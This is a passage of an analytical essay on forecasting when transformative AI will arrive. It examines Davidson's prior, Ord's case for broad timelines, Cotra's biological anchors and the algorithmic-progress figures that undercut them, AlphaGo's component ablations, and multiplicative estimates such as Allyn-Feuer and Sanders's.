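The main objection to priors like Davidson's is that they ignore how well AI works. His isolated forecaster would give the same answer whether AI programs could write software or only play checkers, as long as the field's inputs were the same. Davidson acknowledges that for some people, how well AI works is the most important evidence. He meant his figure as a starting point for a forecaster to adjust.

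When he published the report, he thought the progress visible at the time made AGI less likely in the next few years, because the best systems were still so far from it. Ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 cut his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. In the simplest version of the model, with f at 1/300, if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, a forecaster should give it a 2.6% chance of arriving by 2036, down from 4.2%. Over the same years, forecasters on Metaculus watched AI improve and moved their median date decades earlier. Some of them may have overreacted, but it would be odd to count those years only as six more failures to build AGI.

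Chess shows how much a forecaster can lose this way. Suppose someone in 1988 had used Davidson's formula, counting from 1956, to predict when a machine would beat the world champion. The formula would have given a 2.6% chance of success by 1997 with f at 1/300, and a 10% chance with a more generous 1/50. The machine's win in 1997 doesn't refute the formula, since events with a 10% chance do happen. But Davidson agrees that a prior like his is of little use when there is a dependable trend to extend, as there was in chess.

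Mitchell's fallacies are a good reason for a forecaster to give less weight to recent advances in AI, but giving those advances no weight is much harder to justify.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord takes recent progress into account and is still very uncertain. In *Broad Timelines* he argues that people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates instead of choosing between short and long timelines. His median of 2038 is far earlier than Davidson's model would suggest. The gap comes mostly from what Davidson deliberately left out, not from uncertainty, since both men stress how little anyone knows.

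One of Ord's reasons for giving a wide range of dates is that well-informed people disagree. A forecaster with a narrow range has to assume that almost everyone outside it is wrong, including people who know just as much and often have expertise in other fields. Ord suggests that averaging the forecasts Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave in 2023 would be a reasonable approach. If three people gave AGI a 50%, 20% and 5% chance of arriving within five years, the average would be 25%. The two extremes have since moved closer together, as Kokotajlo's dates have become later and Erdil's earlier. Erdil's median for the automation of remote work is now 2045.

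Ord also points out that the individual forecasts are already broad. The most likely year in Kokotajlo's forecast is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that AI will match top human experts at virtually all mental tasks by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Someone who hears only "2028" or "2030" will think he is far more certain than he is, and may dismiss him if that year passes without such AI.

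Averaging protects a forecaster from one person's mistake, but not from a mistake that everyone shares. If all three experts overestimate how much recent progress matters, their average will contain the same error. The 1989 chess poll is mildly reassuring because, although most of the answers were too late, they were spread widely enough that anyone who took the whole range seriously would have been ready for a computer champion in 1997.

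A wide range of dates is harder to plan with than a single date, and Ord warns that some officials may just pick whichever plausible date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He warns that others may wait for the uncertainty to clear, which probably won't happen until it is too late to do much.

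Ord recommends preparing for early arrival somewhat more than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least ready then. But he also defends slow projects, such as training students or founding a research field. He used to think it was too late to write another book, which takes about five years to plan, publish and have an effect. He now puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book would probably still come out in time.

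## The biological anchors forecast of 2020

Davidson's prior left open how much work AGI requires. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had tried to estimate this a year earlier in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). She used quantities from biology, such as the computation a brain performs in a lifetime, as guesses at the computation needed to train an AI. She then forecast when a company could afford that much computation, and arrived at a median of around 2050.

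Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defines transformative AI (TAI) on his blog, Cold Takes, as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". He has in mind systems that can automate essentially everything people do to advance science and technology. In its summary of Cotra's work, Epoch AI explains that she treated computation as a key bottleneck, which turned a vague question about dates into one about a measurable quantity.

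### Six comparisons with biology

The lifetime anchor assumes that training an AI takes about as much computation as a person's brain performs while growing up. Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ operations over 30 years. By 2020, GPT-3 had used nearly a third of that without having a transformative effect, and Cotra deliberately lowered the probability of such small requirements.

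The evolution anchor, at the other extreme, is the 10⁴¹ operations that Davidson borrowed as an upper limit. It covers the computation that all nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. Nearly all of those nervous systems belonged to nematodes, which are tiny worms.

The genome anchor is based on the fact that human DNA contains less than a billion bytes of information, yet is enough to specify a brain that can learn. It assumes an AI needs about as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as the genome has bytes, but must still perform about as many operations a second as a brain.

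Cotra gave the most weight to three anchors based on neural networks, the type of program behind today's AI. They assume a network that performs 10¹⁶ operations for each second of human-speed thought. That is ten times her estimate for the brain, to allow for the cruder designs of 2020. Judging by the networks of the time, such a program would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The computation needed to train it is:

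**training computation = operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples**

Larger networks need more examples. The length of each example, which Cotra calls the effective horizon, is roughly how long the program must act before anyone can tell how well it did. Someone can judge a guess at the next word immediately, a customer-service call after a few minutes, and a company's strategy perhaps only after years.

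With a horizon of one second, Cotra's median requirement was about 10³¹ operations, which implies about 10¹⁵ examples. If each example lasted a year, training would take about 30 million times as much computation, so her three neural network anchors, for short, medium and long horizons, run from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations. She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. Short horizons might be enough for over 5% of paid work, including customer service, routine programming and booking appointments. But natural selection shaped human abilities over generations that lasted years, so an AI might need equally slow feedback to acquire some of them.

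Cotra gave the six anchors a combined weight of 90% and the possibility that all six were much too low the other 10%. According to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an article on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, her median requirement was about 10³⁵ operations.

### From a quantity to a date

The requirement is based on the algorithms of 2020, so Cotra had to forecast how fast better algorithms would reduce it. She also had to forecast how much a company would spend on one training run and how much computation a dollar would buy.

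In her model, the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025, when a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ operations. Spending then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of a leading country's GDP. The price of computation halves every two and a half years, and better algorithms make each operation about 1.3 times as useful each year.

The arrival formula then gives a date:

1. The largest training run of 2025 uses $1 billion × 4 × 10¹⁷, or 4 × 10²⁶ operations.
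2. Five years of better algorithms make these worth about 3.7 times as much, or 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations with the algorithms of 2020.
3. That leaves a gap of about 8 orders of magnitude to 10³⁵.
4. Spending grows 1.4-fold a year, computation per dollar 1.3-fold and algorithms 1.3-fold. Together they give 2.4-fold growth, or 0.37 orders a year, which closes the gap in 21 years, in 2046.
5. Spending reaches its limit in the early 2040s, and the slower growth after that pushes the date to about 2049.

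These are round numbers, but the result is close to Cotra's median. Unlike Davidson's prior, a calculation like this contains several forecasts that people can check long before AGI arrives.

### Checking the growth rates

In 2025 John Crox compared the growth rates in Cotra's and Davidson's models with Epoch's newer figures. Alexander discusses the comparison in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Effective compute in the table means the computation used to train a model multiplied by the gain from better algorithms:

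| Growth per year | Cotra's forecast | Epoch's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training run | 1.8-fold (1.4 × 1.3) | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 2.4-fold | 10.7-fold |

Alexander thinks Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computation, and that her forecast failed because of algorithmic progress. She forecast 4 × 10²⁶ operations for 2025, about 1,300 times what GPT-3 used. Growth at Epoch's 3.6-fold a year would have produced about 2 × 10²⁶, so she was within about a factor of two. Epoch estimates that algorithms improved about 240-fold over the same five years, while she had expected less than 4-fold. Alexander's judgment looks generous next to the first row, partly because companies have been training their models for longer, which she left out, and partly because the 1.4-fold growth in spending is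 what she expected after 2025. She expected much faster growth before then.

Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but Cotra's long-run forecast has it growing 2.4-fold a year. At the faster rate, her gap of 8 orders of magnitude would have closed in 2039, about a decade before her median forecast.

Correcting either growth rate makes a large difference to the date. Each row of this table starts in 2025 with a gap of 8 orders and ignores the limit on spending:

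| Growth from 2025 | Effective compute per year | Orders a year | Years to close the gap | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's forecast | 2.4-fold | 0.37 | 21 | 2046 |
| With Epoch's figure for computation | 4.7-fold | 0.67 | 12 | 2037 |
| With Epoch's figure for algorithms | 5.5-fold | 0.74 | 11 | 2036 |
| With both | 10.7-fold | 1.03 | 8 | 2033 |

The real gap in 2025 was smaller than 8 orders of magnitude because algorithms had already improved so much. Allowing for that brings the last date forward to about 2031.

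Crox reached a similar date by updating Davidson's 2023 model, which also lets AI speed up AI research. The update moved the date when AI can do all economically valuable work from about 2040 to about 2030. Epoch's numbers alone moved it only to 2034, although Alexander attributes the new date to them. The rest of the change came from cutting the required computation by nearly four orders of magnitude. Crox justified the cut by estimating that AI could already automate 1% to 10% of AI research tasks in late 2024, a figure much harder to check than a growth rate.

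Tenfold growth may not last, either. Crox expected that beyond about 2030 the leading companies would each have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars to keep pace. In the comments under his Astral Codex Ten article, Alexander guessed that a collapse in AI investment would delay progress by only a year or two, because Google or another rich company would buy the data centres and carry on. A reader replied that nobody would then build new chip factories, so the computing power added each year would stop growing.

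If spending had levelled off in 2025 while hardware kept improving 1.3-fold a year and algorithms 3-fold, the gap of 8 orders of magnitude would take 14 years to close instead of 8. It may take even longer, since researchers need computation to test new algorithms.

### Why the forecast for algorithms was too low

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on the OpenAI study of image recognition that Davidson also used. In that study, Hernandez and Brown measured how much computation later networks needed to match AlexNet's 2012 score. The requirement halved about every 16 months, so algorithms became about 1.7 times as efficient each year.

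She then lowered this to about 1.3. Image recognition is a narrow task with a clear score, so researchers could work directly on improving it. Transformative AI did not yet exist, so nobody could directly measure how quickly the computation needed to train it was falling. She thought it might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement. Her reasons were sensible, and she warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

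Measured in orders of magnitude, Cotra's caution explains only about 30% of the error. The rest is the difference between the 1.7-fold annual growth that Hernandez and Brown found and the 3-fold annual growth that Epoch found. If she had used 1.7 in her model, the gap of 8 orders of magnitude would still have taken until about 2041 to close.

Alexander says this was the only study of algorithmic progress at the time, but Cotra also cites Grace's 2013 survey of six fields of computing. She didn't examine it in detail because most of it predated the boom in neural networks. The survey wouldn't have helped much, since even the fastest halving time she quotes from it, 13 months, equals only 1.9-fold growth a year.

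Alexander attributes the rest of the error to researchers having already found most of the easy improvements for a task like matching AlexNet, while the most advanced AI still had plenty of room for better methods. He writes that later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can vary by an order of magnitude with the difficulty of the task. Progress on a narrow task seems to have understated progress in the leading models, whereas Cotra had thought it would overstate progress towards transformative AI.

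### Algorithms that save more at scale

Some algorithmic improvements also seem to save more computation in larger training runs, according to a 2025 study of the origins of algorithmic progress by Gundlach and colleagues. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, works better than older designs at the size of current models but worse in small ones.

Suppose, for example, that a new design halves the computation needed for a training run of 10²⁰ operations, and that the factor saved doubles with every tenfold increase in scale. In a run of 10²⁵ operations, the design saves a factor of 64. The design alone gives a gain of 0.3 orders of magnitude at the smaller scale, and the extra computation alone gives 5. Together they give 6.8, of which 1.5 comes from the synergy between them.

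Tests of the design in small models would show a twofold improvement and tests in large models a 64-fold one, even though nobody had discovered anything in between. This may be another reason why the AlexNet figure was too low. Hernandez and Brown held the score fixed, so the training runs they compared got smaller as algorithms improved, and improvements that help mainly in huge runs would hardly have shown up.

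It also complicates forecasts like Cotra's, which multiply the growth of computation by the growth of efficiency as if the two were independent. If some of the measured progress in algorithms happened only because companies trained larger models, that part will slow when the models stop growing. A forecaster who expects spending to level off should therefore lower the growth rate for algorithms too. While computation is still growing fast, the same synergy helps explain why progress can be faster than either input alone would suggest.

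### How fast algorithms improve

Epoch AI's estimate that algorithms improve 3-fold a year is uncertain. It says that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls several-fold each year, and possibly by a factor of ten or more. Relaxing some of the statistical assumptions can change an estimate by almost an order of magnitude. If the computation used in the largest run grows 3.6-fold a year, a gap of 8 orders of magnitude takes 12 years to close when algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year, 8 years when they improve 3-fold and 5 years when they improve 10-fold.

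Researchers have difficulty judging when two models are equally capable, because old and new models have seldom taken the same tests. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used 1,324 scores to put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test. A model should score about 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its ability, more on easier tests and less on harder ones. Researchers can then compare models that never took the same test, and study how much computation models of equal ability needed in different years.

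With this method, Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms are improving somewhat faster than earlier studies had found, though their results were broadly consistent with those studies. They acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model. Anthropic's Claude models, for instance, did better on a programming test than their overall ability predicted and worse on a test that involved images. The estimate also depends on which models researchers include. If a company trains a model inefficiently, the next model of equal ability will seem to show a large advance in algorithms.

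Epoch also thinks much of what people call algorithmic progress may be better training data. This doesn't affect Cotra's calculation, because a model that reaches the same ability with half the computation closes the gap just as much whatever the reason. But it matters for extending the trend, because gains from better data may end earlier or later than gains from new ideas.

### Yudkowsky's objection

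Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thought the whole method was flawed. He didn't believe biological quantities were a guide to how much computation an AI needs, and he expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant.

Computer chess supports him on the first point. Nobody could have worked out how fast Deep Blue needed to search by measuring Kasparov's brain. A machine that solves a problem differently may need far more or far less computation than a person. Cotra's extreme anchors are especially open to this objection, because it is hard to see why how many operations ancient worms' nervous systems performed should affect how a company trains a neural network.

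Alexander answers that the extreme anchors hardly matter because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. A forecaster who kept only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, would get almost the same date. But this shows only that the average is insensitive to the extremes, and Yudkowsky would say the middle anchor has no better connection to AI than the others.

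*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, from Open Philanthropy's side of the debate, objects that Yudkowsky mostly attacks assumptions Cotra didn't make. Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends using her work to set limits on when transformative AI is likely, a more modest aim than predicting the date. If enlarging today's networks would be enough to produce transformative AI by the 2050s, discovering a better method could only bring the date forward.

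Yudkowsky made a similar point to explain why he expected AI sooner than Cotra did. He argued that either neural networks would succeed quickly, or people would look for something better and probably find it before the 2050s. Alexander thinks the first is happening. No approach has replaced neural networks since 2020, although around 2024 companies began to get much better results by having trained models use more computation on each question. Alexander considers this change too small to explain Cotra's error. But it weakens her method, because her model measures training computation and would miss gains from using a trained model differently.

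The modest version still requires the anchors to be high enough. The evolution anchor leaves out the computation needed to simulate animals' environments, which could be many orders of magnitude greater, so even 10⁴¹ operations may not be a safe upper limit.

The blogger nostalgebraist criticised Cotra's elaborate model for a different reason: it depended on one or two uncertain numbers. He mainly questioned the assumption that computation would keep getting cheaper, and mentioned the forecast for algorithms almost as an aside. He was right about the model but emphasised the wrong number. A better estimate of how fast algorithms improve would have improved the forecast more than years of careful work on brains and genomes.

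### Cotra's revisions

In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040. A commenter under Alexander's article finds the timing suspicious because Cotra attributed the change mostly to further thought and conversation rather than to events, yet her forecast moved in the same direction as opinion around her. The commenter suspects that social pressure had kept the original date late enough to seem respectable, and that if Cotra had used a higher figure for algorithms, she would have changed another number to compensate.

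Alexander looked into this and came to doubt it, because her other inputs were mostly right and the AlexNet study left her little choice about the remaining one. The commenter replied that she did have choices, since about five changes in the 2022 revision shortened the forecast, and none was simply faster algorithmic progress. This is fair, but it doesn't show why she made her original choices. She also revised her forecast before ChatGPT was released and early dates became much more popular.

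### The date is still open

AI hasn't yet automated everything people do to advance science and technology, so nobody can say whether Cotra's date was too early or too late. People can grade her forecasts of spending, hardware and algorithms, but they can only compare her date with other predictions. Most current forecasts are earlier, and Alexander writes that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible.

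Alexander also argues that existing AI rules out the short-horizon anchor, because models already complete most tasks that take people a few seconds and many that take hours. This confuses two meanings of "horizon". METR measures the length of the tasks a finished model can complete, while Cotra's horizon is the length of each training example. A model trained mainly to predict the next word can still write a program that would take a person an hour.

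A fairer test is to wait until effective compute reaches each anchor. Starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020 and growing 10.7-fold a year, it would be about 5 × 10²⁹ in 2026, still below the lowest neural network anchor. If growth continued at that rate, it would reach the anchors in these years:

| Anchor | Operations, with 2020 algorithms | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, before Cotra's adjustments | 10²⁴ | 2021 |
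| Neural network, shortest horizon | 10³¹ | 2027 |
| Cotra's overall median | 10³⁵ | 2031 |
| Neural network, longest horizon | 10³⁸ | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2037 |

The simplest version of the lifetime anchor has already failed, as Cotra expected. The others span ten orders of magnitude, but at this rate of growth effective compute would cross that range in only a decade. At the rate Cotra forecast, it would take 27 years. If growth slows, the later dates in the table will be delayed the most. If effective compute passes 10⁴¹ and AI still can't do the work of scientists and engineers, Yudkowsky will have been right that the anchors are a poor guide to how much compute AI needs, though he expected it to need less.

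## Computer Go and the gain from combining techniques

In Cotra's model, a new way of combining existing methods counts only as an improvement in algorithms. In the board game Go, a program that used such a combination beat one of the world's best players about eight years earlier than a leading expert had expected.

The expert was Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone. In 2014, after the program had beaten a top professional with a head start of four stones, he guessed in *Wired* that it would take about ten more years to win without one. In *Go-bot, go*, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) were confident that programs would eventually match the best players, but gave no date and noted that progress had slowed. HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play* had predicted 2035. Its writer didn't see how programmers could give a machine the knowledge of strong players, who often say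 that a position has "better shape" but can't explain what they mean. Like Hofstadter with chess, he was wrong about which method the problem needed, because a program could learn good shape from examples without anyone explaining it.

Other forecasts were much better. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Brundage (2016) reports that the games researcher Michael Bowling said in 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in computer Go and got a date of 2015, which was one year too early. The trend then slowed, so the same extrapolation in 2014 would probably have given a later date, though Brundage doubts that date would have been ten years away.

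In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none, though Fan won two of five faster, informal games. When DeepMind announced the result in January 2016, Schaeffer told Scientific American that the program might beat the very best players within a year or two. In March, less than two months after the announcement, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

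Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, writes in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that AlphaGo's victory came a decade earlier than many experts thought possible. Brundage objects that nobody had surveyed experts rigorously, and that people who call the victory sudden tend to quote the pessimists.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess. Looking 12 moves ahead therefore produces nearly 20 billion times as many lines of play in Go as in chess. Scoring the positions at the end of those lines is also harder, because the value of a stone depends on all the stones around it.

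From about 2005, Go programmers had their programs play each position out to the end many times, using quick, partly random moves, and count the wins instead of scoring the position itself. If these quick games, called rollouts, end in a win 73% of the time after one move and 54% after another, the first move looks better. The program then runs more rollouts on the promising moves and the replies to them. Schaeffer and colleagues thought this method, called Monte Carlo tree search, was the best way to master Go.

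DeepMind kept the search and added neural networks to it. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe how they did it:

1. They trained a policy network on 30 million positions from games that people had played online. The network learned to predict the human player's next move, and was right 57% of the time. The best earlier network managed 44%.
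2. They made a copy of this network and had it play about 1.3 million games against earlier versions of itself. After each batch of games, they adjusted the copy to make winning moves more likely. This is reinforcement learning from self-play. The copy eventually won more than 80% of its games against the original.
3. They had the improved copy play another 30 million games, took one position from each, and trained a value network to predict who would win. They had first tried using many positions from each human game, but the network memorised the results instead of learning to judge positions.
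4. They used the original policy network to suggest moves for the tree search, and the value network and rollouts to score the positions it reached.

To choose which move to examine next, the search adds a bonus to each move's average result so far and picks the move with the highest total. The bonus is proportional to P ÷ (1 + N), where P is the probability the policy network gives the move and N is how often the search has already tried it. Suppose the network gives one move 40% and another 10%. The first move's bonus starts four times as large, but after three tries it equals the bonus of the second move, if that is still untried. So the search begins with moves a strong player might choose and gradually tries others. When it reaches a new position, it averages the value network's estimate with the result of one rollout. After many thousands of these steps, AlphaGo plays the move it has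 tried most often.

Most of these techniques already existed. Coulom had published an early version of the tree search in 2006, and a backgammon program had learned from self-play in the 1990s. According to a University of Alberta timeline, DeepMind and researchers in Edinburgh independently built networks in 2014 and 2015 that predict Go moves. But DeepMind also improved the individual techniques, and nobody had made a value network that worked well for Go before. Combining techniques therefore can't explain all of AlphaGo's success.

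A stronger network did not always make the search stronger. The policy network improved through self-play was stronger on its own but worse at guiding the search. Silver and colleagues suspect that people consider a wider variety of good moves, whereas self-play trains a network to concentrate on one. In another test, a larger network beat the standard one in 69% of games when each played without search. With search it won only 5%, because it took more than ten times as long to evaluate each position.

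### What each part added

Silver and colleagues also ran a tournament between versions of AlphaGo with parts removed. They gave each version an Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, and allowed it five seconds a move on one machine. When they removed the policy network, a simpler move predictor took its place in the search.

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Search with rollouts | 1,457 |
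| Policy network alone, without search | 1,517 |
| Search with value network | 1,655 |
| Search with value network and rollouts | 2,077 |
| Search with policy network and value network | 2,177 |
| Search with policy network and rollouts | 2,416 |
| Search with all three | 2,890 |

For comparison, Crazy Stone had a rating of 1,929 and Fan Hui 2,908. The difference between two ratings, D, gives the stronger player's chance of winning:

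**chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))**

The full version was rated 474 points above the one without a value network, which implies that it would win 94% of their games. It was rated 713 points above the version without rollouts, which implies 98%. It actually won 95% and 99%. The ratings don't always fit the results this well. The policy network alone beat the rollout version 78% of the time, although their ratings imply 59%.

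Adding the policy network alone to search with rollouts raises the rating by 959 Elo points, and adding the value network alone raises it by 620, for a sum of 1,579. Adding both raises it by 1,433, which is less than the sum, so there is no synergy on the Elo scale.

The result changes if the starting point is search with the value network. Adding the policy network then gains 522 points and adding rollouts gains 422, for a total of 944, but adding both gains 1,235. So the policy network complements rollouts but overlaps with the value network. The overlap may be partly due to hardware, because each network had all eight of the machine's graphics chips when it ran alone, but the two had to share them when they ran together.

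Elo ratings are only one way to measure strength. This table converts the same ratings into the chance of beating Fan Hui and the chance of beating Pachi, a weaker program with a rating of 1,298. All the gains are measured from search with rollouts:

| Scale | Policy network | Value network | Sum | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo points | 959 | 620 | 1,579 | 1,433 |
| Chance of beating Fan Hui (percentage points) | 5.5 | 0.8 | 6.3 | 47.4 |
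| Chance of beating Pachi (percentage points) | 28.4 | 27.5 | 55.9 | 28.6 |

Against Fan Hui, combining the two networks produces a gain more than seven times the sum of their separate gains. Against Pachi, the combined gain is about half the sum, because either network alone already wins nearly every game. Anyone claiming a synergy therefore has to specify the scale used to measure it. A pass-or-fail test can make an ordinary improvement look like a sudden leap.

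The most useful scale for a forecaster is one on which past progress has been fairly steady, which in games is usually the rating. If Go programs had been gaining 230 points a year, or roughly one amateur rank, adding both networks would have equaled about six years of progress. Nearly all of that would have come from the networks' separate gains. A large jump can come earlier than expected without any synergy if someone adds several good techniques at once.

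### Hardware and effort

Brundage thinks people gave AlphaGo's algorithms too much credit. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook had one or two on its own Go program. DeepMind also used far more hardware than its rivals. With one graphics chip and two seconds a move, AlphaGo was rated 2,181, only about one amateur rank above Crazy Stone. The largest version, with 280 graphics chips, reached 3,168.

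But most of the improvement didn't need a huge cluster. A single machine with eight graphics chips was already 961 points ahead of Crazy Stone. The version that played Fan Hui had 22 times as many chips, and the extra hardware added only 250 points.

Credit is also hard to divide between hardware and algorithms. Going from one graphics chip to two raised AlphaGo's rating by 557 points, but Crazy Stone didn't use graphics chips. The chips were valuable because AlphaGo had large neural networks to run on them, and those networks would have been too slow without the chips. Brundage suggests that the same project might not have reached a superhuman level ten or twenty years earlier.

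Other programmers were also starting to combine neural networks with tree search. Facebook's program rose two or three ranks in a few months, and an experimental version of the program Zen briefly ranked even higher. Even without DeepMind, another program would probably have beaten the best players well before 2024.

### The number of possible combinations

AlphaGo is one successful combination, but there is a more general argument for expecting others. In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman modelled new ideas as combinations of old ones. With n techniques there are n(n − 1) ÷ 2 possible pairs, and 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible combinations of two or more:

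| Techniques | Pairs | Combinations of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 26 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 190 | about 1 million |
| 40 | 780 | about 1 trillion |

Each success also becomes a new technique that people can combine with the rest. A forecaster who extends the progress of each technique separately leaves out the gains from combining them, and may predict too late a date.

In Weitzman's model, possible ideas eventually become so plentiful that growth depends on how many of them people can afford to develop, so he didn't conclude that progress would explode. A laboratory that can test 100 combinations a year gains little when the number available rises from a thousand to a million, unless it can tell which are promising. AlphaGo's developers chose well partly because some of them had spent years on computer Go. They also needed about a month of computing on 50 graphics chips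 to train the main networks, so even a well-chosen combination was expensive to try.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel makes a bolder claim about AGI. He thinks a general mind needs several kinds of memory and learning that help each other when one gets stuck, which he calls cognitive synergy. For example, a program that reasons logically might face thousands of possible next steps, and a program that finds patterns could pick out the ones that worked in similar cases. AlphaGo's policy network helps its search in a similar way.

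Goertzel also argues that a system with one part missing might perform so badly that progress towards the whole would be hard to see. If so, AGI could surprise people who judge progress by how well unfinished versions work. But removing any one of AlphaGo's three main parts still left a program stronger than Crazy Stone, so anyone who tested the partial versions would have seen that DeepMind was making progress.

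A proper test of Goertzel's claim would compare a general system with versions that lack one or more parts, as Silver and colleagues did with their Go program. His own projects haven't produced an AGI to test this way. The evidence for cognitive synergy in general systems is still mostly theory and small examples, and success at one board game doesn't add much to it.

### When every part is necessary

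If AGI needs every one of its components, a longer list of components means more ways for it to be late. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, apply this reasoning to AI that can do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour. Allyn-Feuer had correctly predicted in 2016 that driverless cars wouldn't be close to commercial use by 2021, and Sanders worked at OpenAI. They list ten things that must happen by 2043, and estimate the chance of each on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

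| Step | Chance | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Enough chips and electric power | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.7% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.7% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.5% |
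| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.4% |
| No derailment by economic depression | 95% | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Even if every step had an 80% chance, the product would be only 11%.

Critics reply that the steps are correlated, because whatever makes one easy will often make others easy too. Suppose AI is equally likely to be an easy problem, where each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success, or a hard one, where each has a 25% chance. Any single step then has a 57.5% chance. Multiplying ten of these together gives 0.4%, the same answer as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reach. But the chance that all ten succeed is about 17%, because half the time the problem is easy, and then the chance is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%.

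They anticipated this objection. Each of their estimates is supposed to assume that the earlier steps succeeded, and multiplying the estimates is correct if they do. They raised their estimate for chip production because a world close to AGI would build factories faster, and lowered those for avoiding war and regulation because AGI would frighten governments, so correlation doesn't always raise the estimates. It is hard to judge how much to adjust. In the invented example, a forecaster who has seen nine steps succeed should give the tenth about 90%, but it is hard to imagine nine successes vividly enough to do that.

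Critics also object that AI developers could bypass some of the steps. Thousands of copies of a program can practise at once, so AI may not need to learn faster than a person from the same amount of experience. AI that could do research might also help design the robots and chips that later steps require. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they chose steps general enough to cover the alternatives. Driverless cars offer some support for their view, because Waymo still had to learn about construction zones on real roads despite simulated practice.

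A large success at one step can also make up for a failure at another. If better algorithms cut the computation AGI needs by a factor of a thousand, AGI could be feasible with more expensive chips and fewer factories. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow for this in their estimate of running costs, but they assume the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. Cotra's central estimate was 10¹⁵, at least 100,000 times lower. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think today's hardware is about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain, so using her figure would close nearly the whole gap. Raising the probability of the running-cost step from 16% to 80% would raise their final estimate from 0.4% to 2%.

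Two per cent is still low, mostly because their definition requires robots, mass production and a low price. AI that can do most office work at a high cost needs none of these. By their own figures, there is a 24% chance that by 2043 there will be algorithms that can learn nearly any human task faster than people do.

### Three techniques

Whether extra techniques bring a milestone closer depends on how many of them it needs. Suppose three techniques each have an independent 50% chance of being ready within ten years. If any one of them is enough, the chance of reaching the milestone in that time is 87.5%, because all three would have to fail for it to be missed (0.5³, or 12.5%). If all three are needed, the chance of reaching it is only 12.5%.

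| What the milestone needs | Independent techniques | Techniques that all succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 87.5% | 50% |
| Any two of the three | 50% | 50% |
| All three | 12.5% | 50% |

If the techniques are independent, adding a fourth as another alternative would raise the top figure to 94%, while adding it as another requirement would lower the bottom figure to 6%. Correlation makes alternatives less valuable, since they tend to fail together, but it also makes a long list of requirements more likely to be met in full.

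The same techniques can be alternatives for one goal and requirements for another. In DeepMind's tournament, a program needed only one of the policy network, the value network and rollouts, and any one would do, to be stronger than Pachi. Any two were enough to beat Crazy Stone. On a single machine, AlphaGo needed all three to play about as well as Fan Hui.

Rollouts had been worth 713 points in 2015, but two years later they were no longer necessary. In October 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which used a single neural network, no rollouts and no human games. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* records that AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player.

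## Mathematics by language models

Coulom's date for computer Go was a guess one expert gave a magazine. Forecasts of how well language models would do mathematics are much better documented, because people gave probabilities for a particular test on a particular date, sometimes for money. Many of these forecasts predicted slower progress than occurred.

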